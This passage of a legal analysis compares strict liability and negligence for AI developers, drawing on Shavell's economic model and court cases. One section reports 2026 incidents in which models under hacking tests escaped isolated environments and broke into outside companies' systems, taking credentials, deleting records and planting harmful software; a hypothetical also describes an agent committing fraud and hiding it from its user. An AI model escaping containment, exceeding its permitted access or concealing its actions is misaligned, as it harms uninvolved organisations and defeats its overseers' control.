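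The brother would have the usual difficulty proving what the developer did wrong, and he would have less access to the evidence than a customer, who has an account and a record of the conversation. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan wants negligence law to have its own malfunction rule, since one in product liability could not help the brother.

### Models under test that entered outside systems

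In 2026 four developers disclosed that models had entered other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. In the first case to become public, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

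Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. It had been testing several models with some safeguards switched off, and they had escaped an isolated environment and searched for the answers to the test. The models took about 17,000 actions in under two days, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a note by lawyers at Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Drawing on OpenAI's later technical report, Axios (2026) wrote in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the models had reached 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

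The models' activity also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. OpenAI found that the models had used four accounts on four other services, and it promised to notify the services' owners. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, another technology company, said the agent's activity had extended beyond Hugging Face.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check about 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). According to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), two of them had not noticed. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

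The harm in Anthropic's cases varied. One model mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another put harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security vendor's database. A third model entered outside accounts but stopped after concluding that they were real. Anthropic told all the affected parties and agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it called the models' behaviour reckless.

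A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August and blamed a configuration error by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. Irregular said it was the same problem Anthropic had reported, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta did not name the company its model had entered, but the news site The Information reported that the model had altered that company's internal systems.

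Google's models had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. Google confirmed this in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. It said the model had stopped each time it found that the company was real, and that the three companies had been told. Irregular said it had notified every affected developer in late July, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google therefore apparently knew for several weeks before it spoke publicly. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) reports that the model took no information.

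The UK government's AI Security Institute found further cases of hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while testing them, and began building tighter network controls and live monitoring, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### What the victims could claim

None of these victims has an obvious product liability claim. OpenAI described the more capable of its models as a research prototype that it never meant to release, and one of Anthropic's was also an internal model not intended for general release, as Axios reported. Anthropic had released other models involved commercially, including Opus 4.7, but the copies that did the damage were running in tests, without the safeguards customers' copies have. A plaintiff would therefore struggle to show that any sale contributed to the injury. Irregular's tests for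 Google and Meta look like Ramakrishnan's example of private access.

That leaves negligence as the main claim. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would have to show that the developer was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Developers would probably answer that they took reasonable measures and could not have foreseen what the model did, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. California's Assembly Bill 316 stops defendants from escaping liability by blaming the AI itself, but still allows those other defences.

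The facts differ in ways that would matter at trial. Leaving a test environment connected to the internet by mistake is ordinary carelessness that a jury would easily understand, though the developer and the testing firm might each blame the other. OpenAI's environment was meant to be isolated, and its models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, so OpenAI could argue that no reasonable precaution would have stopped them. That argument would be weaker if, as Axios reported, OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. All of these defences will get harder to make over time, because a developer whose model breaks out in 2027 can't plausibly call it unforeseeable.

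The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle for victims than proving carelessness. Hugging Face had to spend money investigating the intrusion and securing its systems, but nobody was injured, and negligence law gives little protection against purely financial loss. Deleted records might count as property damage, but the cost of hiring investigators is less likely to. Ramakrishnan would widen the duty of care to cover financial harm when a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into a company's servers seems to qualify, but courts have not yet adopted his proposal.

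The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act avoids that problem. It lets victims of unauthorised access sue for the costs of investigation and repair as well as lost business, according to *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird. But intent is difficult to establish, because Congress wrote the statute for human hackers and no court has decided whose state of mind counts when a model breaks in without instructions. The firm thinks intent is hardest to prove when neither the developer nor the user anticipated the intrusion, and easier if the company had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls.

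Cohen and colleagues think a provision on recklessly causing damage could avoid this problem. They argue that a company might be reckless if it tells a capable model to exploit software flaws, turns off the safeguards and leaves some connection to outside networks. They cite the 1991 appeal in which a court upheld Robert Morris's conviction, although his self-replicating program had spread through university and government computers without further direction from him. The comparison is limited because Morris put his program on the network himself. The provision also accepts recklessness only for the resulting damage. The defendant must have accessed the computer intentionally, and OpenAI intended its models to stay where they were.

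In August a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under the same statute against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered Amazon customers' accounts. Those agents were acting for the customers, so the ruling gives little guidance on a model that acts for nobody outside the developer. British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the UK's computer misuse statute dates from 1990, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do this kind of damage should be an offence.

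Courts may not answer these questions soon. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, which suggests the first case could come from a government.

### Is release the right place to draw the line?

Traynor justified strict liability mostly on the ground that buyers have to trust products they can't inspect. An engineer who tests a model knows that it is experimental and that its safeguards are off, and has agreed to work with it on those terms, but a teenager using a companion app has not agreed to any such terms. On this view, a developer invites the public to trust its model by releasing it, and should be strictly liable for harm the model causes from then on.

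Release also increases the scale of the danger. A flaw in an unreleased model affects a few hundred employees and whatever systems the model can reach. After release, the same flaw exposes every customer to harm, including children and people who are ill. Customers will also use the model in ways that nobody at the company thought to test.

If developers had to pay for every accident in testing, they might also run fewer or more cautious tests, and then release models they understood less well. OpenAI switched off safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and it would have learned less with them on. Medicine and the car industry face the same problem with clinical trials and road tests.

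These arguments are weaker for outsiders than for buyers and staff. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test. Reliance also explains little about bystanders, because product liability protects them too. The plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver in Florida, for example, had not relied on the driver's app. The need to find faults is a good reason to protect tests, but a developer liable for harm to outsiders would owe nothing when a test stays contained. In Anthropic's first review, six out of about 141,000 runs had gone wrong in this way. Strict liability for those six would have made Anthropic pay for poor containment and would hardly have discouraged the other runs.

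A more serious objection is that a company may keep its riskiest models for itself. OpenAI never planned to release the most capable model in the Hugging Face incident. A developer can profit from such a model without selling it, by using it to speed up research or, as Ramakrishnan suggests, to trade on financial markets. If strict liability begins at release, the public gets weaker legal protection against the models that developers keep for themselves than against those they consider safe enough to sell.

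Negligence fills the gap only if reasonable care is enough to prevent the harm. In Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, a practising lawyer asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. If it can't, some victims will bear their own losses even when courts apply the negligence rule correctly. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly in response to the rogue hacks.

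The rule for abnormally dangerous activities may fit internal testing better than product liability does, because it requires no sale and the developer still controls the model, as a company controls the dynamite it sets off. But the rule is meant for activities that stay highly risky despite care. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. If so, they are a poor example of such a risk. OpenAI's case is a better example, because its models got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

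### Testing longer, staging access or holding a model back

Liability that begins at release gives a developer a reason to delay. Suppose another month of testing would cost $30 million in lost sales but reduce the expected damages from release by $50 million. The developer will wait if it has to pay those damages, but not if it expects to pay nothing. But a longer test period also means more tests, and every incident disclosed in 2026 happened during a test. Imposing liability only for harm after release therefore shifts some risk from customers to outsiders, unless developers also improve their containment.

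Strict liability that applies only from release doesn't necessarily distort the decision to release. Suppose a developer will use a new model for its own research whether or not it releases it, and that this use will cause an expected $40 million of harm to outsiders. Releasing the model would earn another $60 million and cause another $50 million of expected harm. The developer would pay the $50 million and come out $10 million ahead, so it would release the model, which is the right result if benefits to the wider public are left out. The $40 million doesn't affect that choice because internal use causes that harm either way. But since the developer isn't strictly liable for the harm from internal use, it has too little reason to spend money on containment, except to the extent that it fears negligence claims.

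The choice goes wrong when the developer can't both release the model and use it for research, perhaps because it is short of computing power. Suppose that serving customers would displace research that is worth $30 million to the developer and causes $25 million of harm to outsiders. Releasing the model would then leave everyone together $5 million better off, because the $60 million gain from release and the $25 million of avoided harm exceed the $50 million of new harm and the $30 million of lost research. But the developer was never going to pay for the harm from research, so avoiding that harm saves it nothing. It would lose $20 million by releasing the model, so it keeps the model internal.

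Staged access is a compromise between releasing a model and holding it back, and Anthropic's Mythos is the best-known recent example. In April 2026 Anthropic said the model was so "strikingly capable" at hacking that only a small group of trusted organisations could have access. The group, called Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Restricting access gave the owners of important software time to fix such flaws before attackers could use a similar model to find them.

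A restricted release limits how many people a defect can reach and lets the developer learn from the first users before adding more, but it probably doesn't take the model outside product liability. Ramakrishnan's trusted tester examines a model on the developer's behalf, whereas a company that uses Mythos to find weaknesses in its own software looks more like a customer. If the company paid for access, the arrangement would be hard to distinguish from a sale. If it paid nothing, a plaintiff could argue that Anthropic was promoting a commercial product, as with the free shampoo. A developer that wanted to avoid strict liability would have to withhold the model completely.

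Restrictions can also fail. A small group in a private online forum reportedly gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, and kept using it, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). If someone in that group had used Mythos to attack a hospital, the hospital would naturally have complained about how Anthropic and its partners controlled access. That would be a negligence claim, because the model would have worked as designed.

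Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos shows that a developer will sometimes withhold a valuable model even without strict liability, and that doing so has drawbacks. A small hospital outside Project Glasswing, for example, could not use Mythos to check its own systems. The decision is not evidence that strict liability makes developers cautious, because no court had imposed it on a developer and the reason Anthropic gave was the danger of misuse. Fear of negligence suits, regulators or bad publicity may also have contributed. Ramakrishnan notes that in June Anthropic launched a more widely available model, Fable 5, with safeguards that pass queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model.

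Liability could also push a developer towards a riskier kind of release. If a criminal uses a model through a paid interface, the developer's logs may connect it to the attack. If the criminal downloads open weights and runs them on his own computer, the victim may never find out which model he used. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives developers a perverse reason to prefer open weights under both negligence and strict liability. He adds that a court might find that choice unreasonable under negligence, while strict liability has no equivalent check. He probably overstates the difference, because a strictly liable developer would still pay more if open weights led to more attacks that victims could trace. But strict liability adds nothing when victims can't trace the attacks, and even when they can, a developer that releases the weights without a commercial motive would escape product liability.

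## Would strict liability give developers better incentives than negligence?

The economic argument for strict liability is that it makes a company count all the harm it causes, including the harm that remains after it has taken reasonable care. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard version in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He judged each rule by what people gain from their activities, minus the losses from accidents and the cost of preventing accidents. For simplicity, he assumed that the legal system costs nothing to run and that people care only about average losses, and he ignored who ends up richer or poorer.

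### Care and activity level

An injurer in Shavell's model chooses how careful to be and how much of the activity to do. A driver, for example, chooses how attentively to drive and how many miles to go. For a developer, care includes testing and safeguards, and the activity level includes how many models it releases and how many people can use them.

A simplified version of the model needs four symbols:

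- s is the amount of the activity, such as the number of miles.
- x is what the injurer spends on care for each unit of activity.
- L(x) is the expected harm to others from each unit, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. It falls as x rises.
- B(s) is the injurer's benefit from the activity, before the cost of care.

The total that society wants to maximise is then

W = B(s) − s·x − s·L(x)

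The best level of care, x\*, is the one that makes x + L(x) as small as possible. At that level, another dollar spent on care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. The best amount of activity, s\*, is the point at which the benefit of one more unit, B′, equals its full cost:

B′(s\*) = x\* + L(x\*)

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, so its profit equals social welfare. It therefore chooses the socially optimal levels of both care and activity.

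Under negligence, suppose courts require care of x\*. An injurer that spends x\* owes no damages, so each unit of activity costs it only x\*. If it spent less, it would be liable, and each unit would cost it x + L(x), which is always more than x\*. It therefore takes due care. But it goes on expanding the activity until

B′(s) = x\*

and ignores L(x\*), the harm that care does not prevent. Each extra unit brings a smaller benefit than the last, so the injurer ends up doing too much. Shavell's drivers are careful on every mile, but they will go out on a whim because the remaining risk to pedestrians costs them nothing.

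Shavell (2018) adds in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts can enforce only some kinds of care. A construction firm might keep an old crane because it knows an injured person would struggle to prove that the firm should have replaced it. If the firm had to pay for every crane accident, it might buy a new one. AI developers face many choices of this kind. A jury can determine whether a company ran a standard test, but it can hardly judge whether the company should have picked a different training method or hired fifty more people to study how its models work.

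### A release that earns $40 million

Deciding whether to release a model is an all-or-nothing choice about activity level. Suppose a developer has taken every precaution a court would require. Releasing the model would earn it $40 million after the cost of those precautions, but would still cause $60 million in expected harm.

A careful developer releases the model under negligence if it would make any profit, but under strict liability only if that profit is greater than the remaining harm. In this example, it releases the model under negligence, and society as a whole is $20 million worse off. Under strict liability it would lose $20 million, so it holds the model back.

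The release might also bring society $50 million of outside benefits, E, that earn the developer nothing. For example, people who never pay for the model might learn from what others do with it. The developer's own figures would not change, but the release would now leave society better off.

| In millions of dollars | No outside benefits | Outside benefits of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's result under negligence | +40, so it releases | +40, so it releases |
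| Developer's result under strict liability | −20, so it holds back | −20, so it holds back |
| Society's result from a release | −20 | +30 |
| Rule that gives the better result | Strict liability | Negligence |

Society gains from a release whenever the developer's profit plus the benefits to others exceeds the harm that remains after the developer has taken reasonable care. If there are no benefits to others, strict liability always leads developers to the right decision about whether to release. If those benefits are at least as large as the remaining harm, a careful developer under negligence never makes a release that leaves society worse off. If there are some benefits to others but they are smaller than the remaining harm, either rule can lead to the wrong decision. The disagreement over which rule is better is therefore partly about the size of these benefits and harms, which are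 both very uncertain for AI.

This example assumes a stricter rule than most product liability law, under which a developer that took every reasonable precaution may well defeat a design-defect claim. Such a developer would owe the $60 million under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, or under a consumer-expectations test in which its care was irrelevant. Most of the argument about incentives concerns those stricter rules.

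### Customers and strangers

Strict liability matters less when the victims are the company's own customers and they understand the risk. Shavell's example is food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, dirty restaurants lose business even without liability. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen can't charge more for it, so no restaurant has a reason to clean. A negligence rule gets kitchens cleaned, but diners who underestimate the remaining risk will eat out too often. Under strict liability, the price of a meal includes the expected cost of food poisoning, so it no longer matters whether diners judge the risk correctly.

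Chatbot users are like the diners who know only the average. A parent comparing two companion apps has no good way to tell which is more likely to encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts. But Shavell notes that because money can't compensate someone for dying, people who underestimate a risk of death will expose themselves to too much of it even under strict liability.

People who aren't a company's customers have no influence on it through the market. In Shavell's example, careful taxi firms are liable only for negligence, so their fares don't cover injuries to pedestrians and people take too many taxis. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, bases much of his argument on this lack of market influence. He points out that users who have a bad experience can switch to a competitor, but the victim of a cyberattack may never have been a customer of the company whose model the attacker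 used. Strict liability would give developers a reason to protect such people, and he thinks developers are the best judges of how to do it.

The comparison is harder when victims can also protect themselves. In traffic accidents, negligence leads drivers to drive too much. Strict liability with a defence for the victim's own carelessness leads pedestrians to take care but walk too much, because somebody else pays when they are hit. Shavell proved that no rule based on care and harm leads both sides to choose the right amount of activity, since each would have to bear the whole loss. The better rule therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. A hospital can install software updates but can't give up computers to avoid being hacked, so limiting the developer's activity matters more there. The answer is less clear for an adult who decides how many hours a day to spend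 with a companion chatbot.

### Are fault and causation too hard to prove?

In Shavell's basic model, courts can tell whether someone took due care. Weil doubts they can do this for AI. He imagines a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and it hides what it has done from the user. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims would have to name a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and would have prevented the thefts, and they may not be able to. Causation raises the same difficulty as in the companion chatbot case.

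Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin have made a related argument about self-driving cars. They expect negligence suits to become long, expensive disputes over obscure engineering failures.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court doesn't need to understand how a model works internally. In an ordinary case about a car's design, the court looks at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to sell the car, and the number of deaths. When someone sues a company for supervising an employee badly, the court looks at his training and the company's accident rate, without needing to know how his brain works.

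Courts have relaxed the proof of causation even further for whole groups of victims than in the cases of the lost sailor and the increased risk. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California heard claims over DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women and that injured their daughters years later. The daughters couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. Ramakrishnan thinks the asbestos cases were even more important in practice, because courts quietly rewrote the usual rules so that cancer patients could win. In 1970 the same California court had required a hotel to disprove causation after two guests drowned in its pool, which had no lifeguard.

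Courts helped in these cases, but they may not help the victims of the fraudulent emails. DES pills were all much alike, so a company's share of the market was a fair guide to its share of the harm, but AI models differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Thousands of people with the same rare disease also put more pressure on judges than a few people with stolen identities would. Under strict liability, the email victims would not have to show which precaution the developer failed to take. They would still have to show that the developer's model sent the emails, which may be harder.

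### Can the decision to release a model be negligent?

Weil's main argument is that courts examine too few of a defendant's choices in negligence cases. If an SUV runs over a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers similarly, checking whether they used established safety techniques but not whether they should have built or released the model.

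*Your AI Breaks It?* describes a hypothetical developer that runs all the standard tests before release, although its engineers know that the safeguards probably won't hold. Someone bypasses them and uses the model for a huge internet scam. Weil, who wrote the paper, thinks the developer would probably not be liable. Nobody yet knows how to make powerful models reliably safe, so even the best current practice may not be enough, and the responsible choice may be to wait. In a 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil goes further, writing that negligence law has "no purchase" on dangerous behaviour that science can't yet predict or prevent.

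Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong as a matter of law. One can describe releasing a risky model as too much activity or as a lack of care in the business of releasing models, and he finds the second more natural. Courts have also said that it can be negligent to do something at all. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there.

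He accepts that a judge would dismiss a claim against a driver for taking a longer, prettier route. Society tolerates ordinary driving, including some that is hard to justify. He sees no similar tolerance for releasing a model that has a serious chance of doing harm in ways its developer can't foresee. A developer that told a jury it had no means of reducing the danger would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had tried this defence. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions. In the Raine case, OpenAI told the court that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and that the model had passed.

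He seems right that the law allows such a claim, but Weil may be right about how often one would succeed. The drug in the Pennsylvania rule is bad for everybody, whereas a dangerous model may be useful to nearly all its users. The woman in the cricket case lost because balls left the ground so rarely. The Third Restatement also allows judges to rule that a company has no duty when the complaint is that it made the product at all. And if thorough testing is a successful defence, the victims bear whatever harm the tests didn't prevent, which is what Weil objects to.

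To judge the $40 million release under negligence, a jury would have to estimate the profit, the harm and the outside benefits. If it could, it would reach the right answer in both columns of the table, which strict liability can't do. But a jury is far more likely to recognise an obvious case, such as a model that readily explains how to make a biological weapon, than one in which the harm is 50% larger than the profit.

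### Outside benefits and subsidies

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability, which comes from the second column of the table, is that it makes a company pay all the costs of its activity even though the company collects only some of the benefits. He thinks this problem is especially serious for AI models because they are general-purpose tools, like computers or the internet, and much of the benefit of such tools goes to people other than their makers.

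Shavell's answer is to combine strict liability with a subsidy for the activity. A $50 million grant for releasing the model in the example would turn the developer's $20 million loss into a $30 million gain. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, likewise suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that benefits other people. He also thinks critics exaggerate the danger to innovation. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, customers will pay somewhat higher prices and development will continue at about the same pace. Liability would slow development only where the expected harm came close to the benefits, and he wants developers to slow down in those cases. This argument works well only for benefits that customers are willing to pay for.

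Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could work out the right subsidy for such a varied technology. Even if it could, he argues, a subsidy for the company as a whole would not affect the thousands of small decisions about what its model will and won't do.

Suppose that answering questions about the safe dose of a common medicine brings in $1 million a year in extra subscriptions, gives users health benefits worth another $30 million that they don't pay for, and causes $5 million of expected harm because some users deliberately take too much. A developer that must pay for the harm loses $4 million by answering, so it trains the model to refuse. Giving the company $50 million a year regardless of what the model does doesn't change this, because the company keeps $50 million if the model refuses and $46 million if it answers. The government would have to pay more than $4 million specifically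 for these answers, and then repeat the calculation for legal questions, computer code and everything else.

He also expects strict liability to affect which customers developers choose. Some members of the public who talk to a chatbot will be mentally ill, so a developer might prefer to sell to businesses even if the public would benefit more.

The argument is convincing against a rule that makes developers liable for every injury. In Ramakrishnan's example, a lawyer truthfully tells a chatbot that he is researching AI liability, learns the heights of nearby bridges from it, and later kills himself. Few people would want the developer to pay for that without proof of fault. The argument is much weaker when the chatbot invents a dose or urges a user to die, because society loses nothing if developers suppress such replies. Ramakrishnan's narrow exception for egregious behaviour is based on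 this point.

Negligence also depends on someone judging the outside benefits. If legislators can't estimate the social value of answers about medicine, a jury will find it difficult too, though it only has to decide whether answering was reasonable, not estimate its value. Ramakrishnan admits that mistaken verdicts and legal costs could make developers too cautious even under negligence. He suggests that judges dismiss weak claims early, but the more claims they dismiss, the more often careless developers will escape liability.

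### Misuse and other companies' changes

Many of the worst harms would involve a wrongdoer other than the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Another model makes it easy to send large numbers of emails, and a criminal uses it to spread malware. Neither model has malfunctioned. Under a completely general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay in both cases just because its model made the crime possible. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept that.

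The same issue arises when others modify a developer's model. In Ramakrishnan's third example, a developer gives a university a copy of its newest model, and the university carelessly trains it further to diagnose rare diseases. A patient gets the wrong diagnosis as a result. Ramakrishnan would hold the university liable but not the developer, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. He says developers would be less willing to share their models for good purposes if they had to pay in such cases.

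His reasoning draws on the law about component parts. Courts have refused to hold the manufacturer of a sound part strictly liable when another company builds it into a defective product, partly because the manufacturer could hardly insure against every product that might contain the part. A general-purpose model has an even wider range of possible uses.

The university case seems less troubling than the tutor case. The developer has a contract with the university, so it could require the university to cover any damages caused by the university's changes. The university would then have a strong reason to be careful, even if the patient sued the developer. The developer has no such arrangement with a thief. It can watch for suspicious requests, but a thief's request for a programming lesson looks the same as a student's.

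Weil's proposal is narrower than the rule Ramakrishnan attacks with these examples. Weil wants courts to apply the law of abnormally dangerous activities, under which a defendant pays only for harm that comes from what makes the activity so dangerous. A blasting company pays for damage from flying rubble, but not if a pedestrian trips over its cables. A rule like this would cover help with designing a new disease, but probably not a programming lesson.

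Ramakrishnan replies that the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid without human help has a very dangerous ability, but it is unclear how a court should classify a model that finds weaknesses in complicated software, or one that finds them only in simple software. These models differ in how much harm they are likely to do and how good the reason is for releasing them, and courts already consider both under negligence. He adds that once many models can carry out such attacks, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers. Difficult boundaries are common in law, though, and Weil's rule would at least settle the extreme cases without an argument about how careful the developer had been.

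The computer scientist Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach to particular applications and not to the underlying models, which would excuse the models' developers altogether. Ramakrishnan calls this position indefensible. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies licensed by the government certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care, and that certified developers be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence, product liability or strict liability according to the use and the type of harm, rather than one rule for everything. Their approach suits these examples, which have little in common except that each involves an AI model.

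### Does liability discourage companies from looking for risks?

A company that tests its product for dangers may create evidence for a future lawsuit against it. The results can help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the injury and show that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan says this has long been a problem with toxic chemicals. American regulators can order the makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods to test their products or report hazards. He thinks the incentive not to test could be stronger for AI developers, because they face no comparable regulator.

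A company that pays regardless of fault has less reason to avoid learning about its own faults. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would therefore solve part of the problem at most, because juries could still award punitive damages and would probably still give more for pain and suffering when a company had behaved badly. He also thinks that research showing what a model can do to people would hurt a strictly liable developer more than one liable only for negligence, because a plaintiff who can prove causation has nearly won a strict liability case.

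He leaves out an opposing effect, which is that strict liability can give developers more reason to test. Suppose a $1 million test has a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw that would cost $5 million to fix and would otherwise cause $50 million of harm. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm saves money by testing, because the test and possible repair cost $1.5 million on average, while skipping the test costs $5 million on average. Under strict liability, it would run the test even if courts didn't know the test existed. Under negligence, it has the same reason to test only if it thinks a court would find it careless to skip the test.

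The result changes if victims can rarely trace their injuries to the model. If successful claims covered only a tenth of the harm, the untested flaw would cost $500,000, so the developer would skip the test. Ramakrishnan's worry is also more serious when a test finds a danger that nobody knows how to remove. The developer then gains only a damaging document from the test, unless it is willing to give up the release.

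*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. This is most plausible under negligence, where a record of careful work is a defence. Under strict liability, the same record might save the developer from punitive damages, but not from paying for the harm.

Negligence has an advantage over strict liability in bringing out information that companies would have kept to themselves. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness will search for internal emails and question employees, and the publicity can hurt a company more than the damages. There is some evidence that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls in this way. A plaintiff who can win without proving fault has less reason to search. The difference may be small for AI, because the possibility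 of punitive damages already gives plaintiffs a reason to look for evidence of fault. The Raine family's claims against OpenAI include strict liability, for instance, but the family still alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch a day before Google.

### Fairness

Some arguments for strict liability do not depend on incentives. The legal scholar George Fletcher believed strict liability is appropriate when one person exposes others to a risk they do not impose in return. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, so each can fairly be expected to accept the risk from the other's careful driving. But a company that stores explosives near houses imposes a risk on its neighbours that they don't impose on it. Shavell rejects limiting strict liability to one-sided risks like this, because a risk that people impose on each other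 can still be worth reducing.

Under Fletcher's principle, the case for strict liability looks strong when a model harms outsiders, such as the patients of a hacked hospital, who did nothing to put the developer in danger. The case is weaker when the model harms an adult who chose to use it and benefited from it, and perhaps weaker still when it harms a business that put the model into its own product.

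An older argument, based on profit, comes from an English case of 1880 in which sparks from a steam traction engine had set fire to a haystack. The judge said that anyone who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage, and that if the machine doesn't earn enough to cover it, the public is better off without the machine. Shavell's model describes strict liability in the same way, but the judge presented it as a matter of justice. The same objection applies, because a machine that doesn't earn enough to cover its damage may still greatly benefit people who pay its owner nothing.

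Strict liability can make a developer pay even when it did everything anyone could have done to prevent the harm, which a developer could call unfair. But if the developer doesn't pay, the injured person bears the loss, and she is usually blameless too. Traynor's point about spreading the cost applies here, because each of a chatbot's many subscribers would pay only a little. Insurance is less certain, since insurers prefer risks they can estimate and nobody has a long record of AI accidents to base estimates on.

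Ramakrishnan thinks that both the law and ordinary moral opinion are divided over when it is fair to hold someone liable without fault. He mostly sets the question aside, partly because the danger of something like a biological catastrophe may matter more than fairness between the parties to a lawsuit. But he relies on fairness when he defends his malfunction rule, arguing that it would be wrong to make a plaintiff with a good claim spend more to prove it just so that the public learns more about the company.

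### The cost of going to court

Shavell's 1980 model assumed that lawsuits are free. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) included legal costs and concluded that product liability often does more harm than good. On average, delivering one dollar to the victim of a product accident takes more than a dollar in legal expenses.

Polinsky and Shavell thought society gets little for the money spent on product liability. Companies already have two reasons to make products safe, because sales fall when products hurt customers and because regulators set standards. Victims often have insurance that pays their bills. Polinsky and Shavell also reported that research had not found a significant improvement in safety from product liability. They concluded that the case for it is weak for many widely sold products, but that it may be worth having where market forces and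 regulation are weak.

Legal costs could change the result of the release example. Suppose the model earned $100 million instead of $40 million, still caused $60 million of harm, and had no outside benefits. A strictly liable developer would release it, and society would gain $40 million. But if the victims had to recover their $60 million through the courts at the average cost, lawyers and experts would cost more than $60 million, which exceeds the entire gain. Negligence suits are expensive too. There would be fewer of them, since careful developers would usually win, but each would take longer because the parties would argue about whether the developer had been careful enough.

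Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), two law professors who specialise in torts, replied in the same journal. They objected to the habit of treating product liability as second-rate regulation or clumsy insurance. In their view, it also gives injured people the power to hold the company that wronged them to account, which a comparison of accident rates and legal fees leaves out. They also thought the evidence too thin to justify giving up the law's safety and compensation benefits.

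Their point about accountability fits some AI cases better than others. Parents whose son died after a chatbot encouraged him may want a court to say that the company did wrong, which a cheque from an insurer would not do. But the point supports product liability in general more than it supports strict liability. It is harder to say what wrong a developer should answer for if it took every reasonable precaution, and a court that finds a developer negligent says much more plainly that it did wrong.

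Polinsky and Shavell's test supports liability for some AI harms more than others. A developer whose chatbot hurts its users can lose customers if the harm becomes public. People who don't use the model can't respond by taking their business elsewhere, and Ramakrishnan describes American regulation of these models as "anemic". Liability is therefore most likely to be worth its cost when a model harms people who never chose to use it. However, they will often be victims of someone else's misuse, and their product claims are hard to win.

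## Which other dangerous products and activities is AI most like?

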